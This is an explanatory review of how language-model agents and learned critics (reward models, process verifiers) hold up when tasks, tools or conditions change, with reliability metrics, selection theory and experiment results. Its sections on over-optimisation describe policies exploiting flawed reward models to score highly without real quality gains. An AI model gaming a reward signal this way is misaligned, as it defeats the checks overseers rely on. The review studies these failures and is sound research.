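# Language-model agents with reasoning traces and learned critics: how reliable they are when conditions change

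## Agents, critics and changing conditions: what is being combined and how reliability is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over several steps. It calls tools or acts in an environment, reads the results, and chooses the next step. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Developers also often add a critic, a second learned model that scores the agent's work or comments on it. Both additions could plausibly make an agent more reliable, since writing out its reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice mistakes, and the critic provides a separate check. But the agent and the critic both learned from past conditions, so it is an open question how much either addition helps once the tasks, tools or surroundings change.

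### The agent loop

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define an agent as a system that receives a high-level goal from a person and splits it into sub-tasks. The agent acts by calling tools or other software, observes the results and updates its plan, repeating until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers once and a model that reasons at length but never acts on anything outside itself.

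For example, a customer might ask an airline's booking agent for a one-way economy seat from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving after 11 a.m. The language model writes a few lines of reasoning (the date and class are fixed, so search first and filter by time afterwards) and then a call to a tool named `search_flights`. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the call and adds the result, say a list of six flights, to the model's context. This result is the observation. The model reasons again, picks the 2 p.m. flight, asks the customer to confirm, and calls the tool that books it. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations is the trajectory, and the model that chose the actions is the policy.

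Now suppose the airline updates its software overnight. The search tool gets a new name, and a bug makes it return an empty list for some dates. The new name is easier to handle because calling the old one produces an error message, and the agent can look up the current list of tools. The empty list is harder because it looks like a valid answer. Under the old software, it meant that the flights were full. The agent may now wrongly tell the customer that there are no flights to Seattle on May 20. Or it may try the day before, get another empty list, and begin to treat the tool as faulty.

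Which of these happens depends partly on the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text the model writes before it acts. The trace becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its next words. If the model writes that an empty list is odd for such a busy route, it is more likely to search again. Mistakes can also carry forward this way, because once "there are no flights" is in the trace, later steps tend to build on it.

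### Critics and checkers

Some tasks need no learned judge because a checker can determine correctness. A checker is a program, test or rule, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with a known answer. For the booking agent, a checker could compare the airline's database after the run with the correct final database. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a checker needs a reference answer or specification, which many tasks lack, and that it usually gives a result only at the end. For the booking agent, somebody has written down the correct final database in a test suite, but there is no such reference in live service.

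Learned critics fill that gap. An outcome reward model reads the task $x$ and all the steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of a finished attempt and returns one number, $r = R(x, s_1, \dots, s_n)$. If each training attempt carries a label $y$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, training typically minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\,[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,],$$

which is small when successes score near 1 and failures near 0. If people have instead marked which of two attempts is better, the usual loss is $-\log \sigma(R^{+} - R^{-})$, where $R^{+}$ and $R^{-}$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected attempt and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters in this second method. A model trained that way can rank attempts, but there's no reason to expect a fixed cut-off such as "accept anything above 0.8" to mean much.

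A process reward model scores each step given the steps before it, $r_i = R(x, s_1, \dots, s_i)$. The hard part is deciding what a step's label should mean. Some developers label whether the step is correct. Others label its value, the chance that the attempt will end well from there, which they commonly estimate by letting a policy finish the task many times from that step and counting the successes. The two labels can differ because a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct result. For example, repeating a search after it returns an empty list is sensible, but it won't help if the tool is broken. Value labels also depend on the policy that finished the attempts and on the software it used, so a step from which nine in ten bookings used to succeed may have a much lower value after the airline updates its software.

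Other critics write before they judge. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe the usual design: the critic generates an assessment of the step, and its score is then the probability it gives to the word "yes" relative to "no",

$$r = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}},$$

where the $q$ values are the model's raw scores for the two words. A written comment can go back to the agent as advice, which a bare number can't do, though it costs more time and computing. Fluency is no guarantee here. Some of these critics first draw up a list of criteria, and Liu and colleagues warn that if the list misses an important requirement, the verdict can mislead however good the comments sound.

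In reinforcement learning, "critic" has an older meaning, which can cause confusion. It refers to a value model, a network that predicts how much reward the current policy will collect from a given point onward. The training algorithm compares the actual reward with this prediction, so an action gets credit only for doing better than expected. Developers often discard the value model after training. A process reward model with value labels makes much the same prediction, but developers keep using it as a judge.

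Most process reward models were developed for mathematics. Of the eight text-only models that Liu and colleagues list as representative, seven judge mathematical solutions, and two of those also cover other subjects. Only AgentPRM (2025) judges agents, and its training trajectories come from a simulated web shop and two game-like environments. Results on mathematics should be applied to agents with some caution, because whether a step in a booking is right can depend on what a server does that day, which is not true of a step in a proof.

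### What a critic is for

The simplest use of a critic is best-of-N selection, in which the policy makes N attempts at the task and the critic picks the one it scores highest. This assumes that attempts have no consequences. A booking agent can't buy eight tickets and keep the best one, so it has to either make its attempts in a simulator or stop each one before the purchase.

A critic can also trigger an intervention during a run. It scores the unfinished trajectory after each step, and when the score drops below a threshold, the scaffold pauses the agent, passes on a warning, goes back a step or calls a person. Because the intervention changes the only run, a false alarm can spoil a booking that was going well.

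Review comes later, after the work is complete but before anyone accepts it. The critic reads the proposed booking and either approves it or sends it back with comments for the policy to revise. How much review helps depends on both the critic's ability to find faults and the policy's ability to fix them.

The last use of a critic is to supply the training signal, in one of two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make each next word in examples of the desired output more probable. For agents, the examples are usually successful trajectories, and a critic can decide which ones are good enough to include. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces attempts, a checker or reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the actions behind high scores more likely. The policy learns whatever scores highly, including any errors that the reward model wrongly scores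 as successes.

A critic that does well in one of these roles may do badly in another. According to Liu and colleagues, process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting among multi-step solutions, but their advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The term covers everything from a typing error to a new profession, so it helps to sort shifts by what changes, a division that researchers have used in sandbox experiments on agents:

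- The request. The customer writes "need nyc to seattle may 20, after 11 pls" instead of a full sentence, or asks for a combination that never came up in training.
- The tools. The search tool gets a new name, `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId`, or a function disappears.
- The observations. The tool works as before but its output looks different or means something different, as with the empty list.
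- The whole domain. The airline's agent goes to work for a hospital, with new tools, new rules and new vocabulary.

A fifth kind of shift affects only the critic. Suppose the airline changes only the policy, replacing it with a newer model that writes longer traces and double-checks its searches. The new policy may be better in every way, but the critic now has to judge trajectories unlike any it was trained on. Reinforcement learning produces this shift by itself, because every update moves the policy's trajectories a little further from those the reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models, especially those that return only a score, still generalise poorly when the domain, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes.

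A change in conditions can also lead the agent and the critic to make the same error. If both were trained when an empty list meant a full flight, and it no longer does, the critic may well approve the agent's mistaken answer. The critic is then less useful, because a second check helps most when its errors differ from those of the first.

### What counts as reliable

Benchmarks mostly report average success, which doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task. Suppose two booking agents each succeed 90% of the time. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on each run of any task, while Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If every task is run four times, the share of tasks on which all four runs succeed is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, for A and 90% for B. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. The more lenient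 pass@k requires only one success in k runs, and it reverses the order, with A at 99.99% and B still at 90%. A critic that chooses among the four attempts can therefore help Agent A more, since nearly every task has a good attempt to choose, but it can't help Agent B on the task that always fails.

Current models are still less reliable across a set of related prompts than on single tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models on a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, which groups simple questions into families of four closely related prompts. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When all four answers had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Independent errors would produce roughly the same scores, since $0.96^4$ is 85% and $0.98^4$ is 92%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2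 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The questions have short answers, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results provide little evidence about long tasks with tools.

The most thorough attempt to measure agent reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton group drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and split reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total.

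Consistency is how similar repeated runs of the same task are. If a task succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, its outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the metric depends only on whether the outcomes match. Other metrics compare the actions taken, their order, and how much time and computing the runs use.

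Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. To measure it, the group rephrased the instructions, changed the format of tools and data, and injected faults such as timeouts. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches the outcome. The agent states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 after finishing. The summary metric for predictability is one minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount, with how much harm follows. The group reports safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide a rare disaster. The overall score is the mean of the other three measures.

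The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, with five runs per task. The tasks came from two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, limited here to 26 airline tasks without known grading errors. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but reliability rose only a little. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability also rose more slowly than their accuracy.

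The flatness is partly due to how the score is designed. Consistent failure counts as consistency, so weak agents start with a high score. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one agent with 25.7% accuracy and another with 76.2%, both with a reliability of 0.82, though few people would call them equally dependable. The predictability score instead favors accurate agents, because an agent that always claims full confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. Predictability also accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the highest and lowest overall scores on the tracker. The individual metrics are more informative than the total, and the finding holds up reasonably well on them. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, where the model's accuracy is 62.8%.

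Most models scored near the maximum on robustness to faults and changed formats, but their scores varied much more for rephrased instructions. The fault scores don't show that the booking agent would cope with its empty list, because the tests rarely gave agents an empty result. The experiment injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the testing software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. A fault therefore reaches the agent on about 2% of calls ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$). Empty results make up 2% of those faults, or one call in roughly 2,400. The format changes were also mild, because the software translated renamed parameters back before running the call. Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests cover only a small part of what changes in real use, and leave out migrated databases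 and new versions of an interface.

In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they might be wrong. Agents could become accurate enough that the nature of their remaining failures is unimportant. The researchers reply that high-stakes unsupervised work would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and that they don't see agents on course to reach it. They also concede that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, its progress isn't necessarily slow. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

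As of late November 2026, the tracker did not cover the GPT-6 or Claude Fable generations now in use. Its newest entries were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer evidence is more limited but suggests the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reported on a test of 12 models over 53,100 agent runs. GPT-6 Astra led, but the best agents still failed nearly four tasks in ten, and 15.7% of attempts involved a safety failure.

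A study's date matters more here than in most fields. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the findings and weakened for another 34%. Only three findings had grown stronger, including the tendency of models acting as judges to prefer their own output.

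## What theory predicts when the critic is imperfect

Findings about particular models go out of date quickly, but some limits on critics follow from basic probability and from how developers train them, so these limits apply to any critic model. They also help predict which changes in conditions will mislead a critic and which will make it more useful.

### Where a critic's values come from

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, sets out a simple way to calculate value labels for an agent's steps. (The method shares the name AgentPRM with the web-shop system mentioned earlier but is separate work.) The policy attempts the same tasks many times in a simulator. Let $s$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let $G(s,a)$ be the set of attempts that reached $s$ and then took action $a$. The training target is their average outcome,

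$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in G(s,a)}R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 if attempt $\tau$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. A second model then learns to predict this average. Its loss is the cross-entropy loss given earlier for outcome reward models, with $\hat Q$ in place of the label $y$, and it is smallest when the prediction equals the average. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, because random samples replace an exact calculation.

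There are often few samples. Suppose eight continuations start from one step of the booking task and six end with the right ticket, so the target is 0.75. If 0.75 is also the true chance of success, another eight continuations would contain exactly six successes only 31% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends training on the count, six out of eight, instead of treating 0.75 as exact. Some developers use a cruder "hard" label, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines as 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, a step that leads to success only 10% of the time would be labeled 1 57% of the time.

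Another option is to use fewer samples and rely more on the critic's predictions. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds the target for a step from the rewards over the next few steps plus the critic's estimate of the value after them. On mathematics problems, this made scores more consistent from one step to the next. However, a wrong estimate late in a run affects the targets for earlier steps.

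As the previous section noted, such values depend on both the policy and the software it uses. Written out, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid s)\,R(\tau),\qquad P(\tau\mid s)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,E(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi$ gives the policy's probability of each action and $E$ gives the environment's probability of each observation in reply. A change in either one changes $V$, even if the text of $s$ stays exactly the same.

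Suppose the flight search has just timed out. The old policy retries half the time and otherwise gives up, and a retry works 90% of the time, so the value of this state is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If a new policy always retries, the value rises to 0.9. If the airline's update instead breaks the tool, so that a retry works only 10% of the time, the value under the old policy falls to 0.05. A critic trained on the original runs receives the same text in all three cases and returns about 0.45 for each.

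Weaknesses in the policy that finishes the attempts also distort the labels. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a correct step can get a low score because the policy made a mistake later.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes by which part of a decision process they affect, which helps to show how a critic goes wrong. A change in starting states does not alter the true value of any state, although the critic may meet more states whose values it estimates poorly. The true values do change if actions have different effects, success is defined differently, or the policy chooses actions differently. A change in observations may barely affect the agent's prospects but give the critic text unlike anything in its training data.

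Developers can partly correct for a change of policy. Choudhury keeps each new policy close to the previous one and retrains the critic on fresh attempts after each round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the old policy's outputs need not converge to the right parameters for the new one, however many of them it is trained on. The paper retrains the reward model with more weight on the examples that the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce. Calculating those weights requires the probability of each output under both policies. Developers can get these probabilities for their own models, but they have no such probabilities for an airline's unannounced software update.

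### When good attempts become rare

A critic's approvals can also become less reliable even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a critic passes 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones, and 60% of attempts are good. Out of 100 attempts, it passes 54 good ones and 8 bad ones, so about 87% of what it passes is good. If a change in the tools then cuts the share of good attempts to 10%, the critic passes 9 good attempts and 18 bad ones, so about 33% of what it passes is good.

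The critic's two pass rates are the same in both cases. Its AUROC is also unchanged, because AUROC compares a random failure with a random success and doesn't depend on how common each is. The critic still classifies 81% of attempts correctly, down from 86%. A developer would get no warning from these figures that two in three approvals are now wrong.

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is good by the critic's pass rate for good attempts divided by its pass rate for bad ones, here $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. Before the change, a pass raises the odds from 1.5 to 6.75, and afterwards it raises them from 1/9 to 1/2. For 87% of approved attempts to be good again, the ratio would have to be about 61, so a critic that still passed 90% of good attempts could pass only about 1.5% of bad ones.

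The critic still helps after the change, since an attempt it passes is more than three times as likely to be good as one picked at random. But accepting every attempt it passes no longer works. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the pass rates stay the same after the change. If the new failures look like the old successes, as with the empty list of flights, the critic will pass more than 20% of them.

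### Choosing harder by a flawed score

In best-of-N selection with a perfect critic, more attempts never hurt, though they help less and less. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general upper bound as $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations.

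With a flawed critic, choosing harder can first raise true quality and then lower it. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To study it, researchers need a scale for how hard the selection is. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the policy's original distribution. For best-of-N it is

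$$D_N=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the policy's outputs that score below a given output. The selected output scores higher than the other $N-1$, so selection multiplies its original probability density by $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over selected outputs, $\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. For the highest of $N$ draws, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. This result is exact if scores never tie and an upper bound if they do. The divergence grows slowly with $N$, from 0.64 for 4 attempts to 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000.

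The classic measurements come from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts, then selected by the small models' scores and checked the results with the gold model. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the divergence from the original policy, the gain in true quality followed

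$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning against the same kind of score. In both curves, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, with the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, quality peaks at $d=2$, or about 150 attempts, and the gain is gone at $d=4$, or about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the loss of quality.

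Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall by itself. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping. Strict selection is therefore a distribution shift, even when the tasks and tools stay the same. It was the only shift in these experiments, which used GPT-3 models writing single replies.

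Later theory replaces the fitted curves with guarantees. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a better policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the critic's typical error (the root mean square) on the original policy's outputs. $C$ measures coverage and is large when the better policy's outputs are rare under the original one. The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good attempt. The second rises because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it was under the original policy. A rare output that the critic badly overrates has little effect on the average error, but best-of-N can still select it often. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second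 term is 0.1 at N = 100 and reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at N = 10,000. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall does grow this way for some problems.

The N that minimises the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, again ignoring the logarithm. If a shift makes the critic's error eight times larger, this N falls to about a quarter of its old value. A developer who tuned N under the old conditions would be using too large an N, and might not notice, because measuring $\varepsilon$ requires the true rewards.

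Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule that accepts attempts at random, with a higher probability the further an attempt's score is above a threshold, so no single high score can decide the outcome. The rule's guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows and, up to a constant, matches the best that any method can achieve given $C$ and $\varepsilon$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a related softened selection and finds that it helps when the reward model is poor. Both rules limit how much the critic's errors can distort selection, though they don't remove the errors.

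How much selection a critic can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the quality of outputs as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over the original policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons the critic learned from, and $\rho$ is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given task. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(\rho M)$, selecting harder can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

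The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and critics with 0.6 to 4 billion, based on Alibaba's Qwen3. The best achievable gain rose with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted, although for the smallest critic a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Under either fit, more data helps only a little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The test prompts were new but came from the same collection as the training prompts, so these results don't cover an unfamiliar domain.

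Aouad and colleagues describe $\rho$ as a measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, so it should be smaller in an unfamiliar domain, where the new tasks have little in common with the old. Under the formula, if $M$ is 300,000 and $\rho$ drops from 1% to 0.01%, the ceiling set by the data falls by nearly a third. The number of attempts worth comparing falls about a hundredfold, because the divergence of best-of-N is roughly the logarithm of N.

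The source of the labelled data matters as well as the amount. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) splits the loss from optimising a learned judge into two parts: the judge's remaining error on labelled outputs, and how poorly those outputs cover the ones that optimisation will reach. The first part shrinks as labels accumulate, but the second can be arbitrarily large, and more labels on outputs like those already labelled won't reduce it.

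The results above concern choices among finished outputs. If a critic guides every step, small errors can also add up over a long run. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a model writes strings of "a", "b" and "c". Any string without a "c" is correct, and the aim is to produce all correct strings equally often. The critic is nearly perfect but slightly overrates any string that ends in "a". If the error is 10%, the model picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, the difference is hard to notice. Over 10,000, the expected number of "a"s is almost five standard deviations too high, so the model's distribution of strings barely overlaps with the intended one.

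In a second example, the critic's score lags one step behind, so it shows whether the last choice was a mistake but doesn't help with the current one. Rohatgi and colleagues use this information in an algorithm that goes back a step with a probability that depends on the scores. They prove that this stops a broad class of errors from growing with length. Their method works for text because a model can erase it. An agent can use the method only where it can undo its actions, and it may not be able to undo a ticket purchase, for example.

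### When intervening pays

A critic that interrupts a run can rescue it or spoil it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the balance in a short formula. Run the agent on the same tasks with and without the critic. Let $p$ be the failure rate without the critic, $r$ the recovery rate (the share of those failures that become successes) and $d$ the disruption rate (the share of successes that become failures). The critic rescues a fraction $p\,r$ of all runs and spoils a fraction $(1-p)\,d$, so the success rate changes by

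$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d.$$

This is positive when $p\,(r+d)>d$, which means that the critic helps only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Take invented rates of $r=0.2$ and $d=0.1$, which put the threshold at one third. An agent that fails 30% of the time is just below it, and the critic does slight harm. If a shift then doubles the failure rate to 60%, the same critic becomes useful:

| Per 100 runs | p | r | d | Rescued | Spoiled | Successes without critic | Successes with critic |
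|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 | 7 | 70 | 69 |
| After, same r and d | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12 | 4 | 40 | 48 |
| After, worse r and d | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3 | 8 | 40 | 35 |

In the second row of the table, the critic recovers 8 of the 30 successes lost to the shift, but the agent is still much less reliable than before the shift. The third row may well be more realistic. If the critic misjudges the new conditions, it raises more false alarms, which increases $d$. If the agent can't work around the new problem, warnings rescue fewer runs, which reduces $r$. With the rates in that row, the threshold is 80%.

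However well a critic detects failures, its benefit is limited by the agent's ability to repair them. The recovery rate is roughly the chance that the critic flags a failing run multiplied by the chance that the agent then repairs it. A critic that flagged every failing run and no others would have a disruption rate of zero, but its benefit would still be only the failure rate $p$ times the agent's chance of repairing a flagged run. If the agent fails 30% of the time and can repair a quarter of those runs, a perfect critic can add at most 7.5 percentage points to the success rate.

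Chance also affects the two rates when researchers estimate them from separate runs. Agent A from the previous section succeeds 90% of the time on every task. If it runs twice without a critic, the second run will, on average, "recover" 90% of the first run's failures and "disrupt" 10% of its successes. The net effect is $0.1\times0.9-0.9\times0.1=0$, as it should be without a critic. The difference between the two terms is therefore meaningful even when $r$ and $d$ partly reflect luck, but a high recovery rate alone is poor evidence that a critic works. Vasudev and colleagues measured rates that differ widely between agents. They recommend a pilot on 50 to 100 tasks before deployment and warn that estimates from one domain probably won't carry over to another.

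### Is judging easier than producing?

People often justify adding a critic by arguing that checking work is easier than doing it. The standard example is a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Checking a proposed route takes one pass through it, while every known method of finding one can take exponentially long on large networks. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that for some language-model tasks, a program can check an output quickly even though producing a valid one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Hamiltonian cycle.

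A critic needn't be able to do the agent's job, because learning to check answers can also be easier than learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can become a correct verifier while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor.

These results concern what is possible in principle. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a generation–verification gap that researchers can measure for a particular pair of models. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the outputs of a generator $f$, and let $f_g$ be the same generator after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted its outputs. The gap is

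$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

The relative gap divides the gap by the share of attempts that were bad before filtering. In the base-rate example, filtering raised the share of good attempts from 60% to 87%, a gap of 27 points and a relative gap of 0.68. After the shift, filtering raised the share from 10% to 33%. The gap was nearly as large, at 23 points, but the relative gap was only 0.26.

The gap is positive if the verifier's weights correlate with true quality among the outputs the generator actually produces. Judging doesn't have to be easier than generating in general. But the correlation has to hold for the current generator on the current tasks, and a shift in either can weaken or reverse it.

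Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released in 2023 and 2024, usually with each model judging its own answers. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model that doesn't know a fact when answering usually doesn't know it when checking either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this factual gap, between recalling and recognising, from the computational gap in the network example. The arguments for the computational gap don't support the factual one.

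The argument failed in a different way on Sudoku. Checking a finished 4-by-4 puzzle is easier than solving it, yet only the largest models gained from checking their own solutions. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing because even checking was too hard for them. Those size limits apply to the models of that time, but a current critic could have the same problem on a harder task.

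The gap also shrank as the generator improved and the verifier stayed the same, because better models make errors that are harder to spot. A critic may therefore become less useful when a developer upgrades only the agent.

Producing an answer is sometimes easier than judging one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing gets easier as the share of correct answers grows, because any correct answer will do, while a judge must handle whatever answer it receives, including borderline ones. For example, a booking agent can easily find a customer any flight to Seattle next week, but deciding whether an unusual itinerary with three airlines satisfies every fare rule may be much harder.

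An agent's critic may also lack the information it needs to judge correctly. A checker can verify a round trip because it has both the network and the route. But a critic that reads only a trajectory sees what the tools returned, which may not match the true state of the world. For example, the booking agent may get the same empty list whether the flights are full or the search tool is broken. If the rest of the trajectory is also identical, the critic must give both cases the same score, however capable it is. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from outside the trajectory, such as the results of a second search through another system.

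## Experiments that change the agent's environment

Several experiments from 2026 changed an agent's tools, observations or surroundings without giving it a critic during the run. They show how agents cope with change alone, which helps in judging what a critic adds. Some agents coped well when an error message described the change. Most did much worse when they had to work out the change for themselves, and some ignored even explicit instructions.

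### One model, two kinds of training

In the most detailed of these experiments, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model in two ways and then changed its environment one piece at a time. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2024. They published the study at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and call the problem OpenAgent.

The agent answers questions about places in Beijing with 12 simulated tools. The group replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so the model couldn't answer from memory. The main lookups work in one direction only. The agent can get coordinates from a name, a phone number from coordinates, and a name from a phone number. To locate the place behind a phone number, it has to look up the name first and then the coordinates. Other tools calculate distances and ticket prices. A task takes one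 to six steps.

The 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks draw on separate sets of places. One copy of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce correct trajectories. Another learned by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$0.8\times\text{accuracy}+0.2\times\text{format}.$$

Fixed rules determine both terms, so there was no learned critic. Lv and colleagues then changed the agent's environment at four levels. The first three were how requests and tools look, what the tools return, and the rules and order that the tools follow. At the fourth, they gave the agent impossible tasks and moved it to a new domain.

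| Condition | Original model | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Request reworded | 20.9% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tool name replaced by a random code | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar tool name, new function | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Tool returns an empty result | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
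| Tool returns an error | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Error names a replacement tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Price rule changed | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| Order of lookups reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Medical domain | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The table's figures for changes to a single tool are averages over two or three tests, each changing a different tool. Many of the 880 tasks never use the changed tool, so the loss on the affected tasks is larger than these averages.

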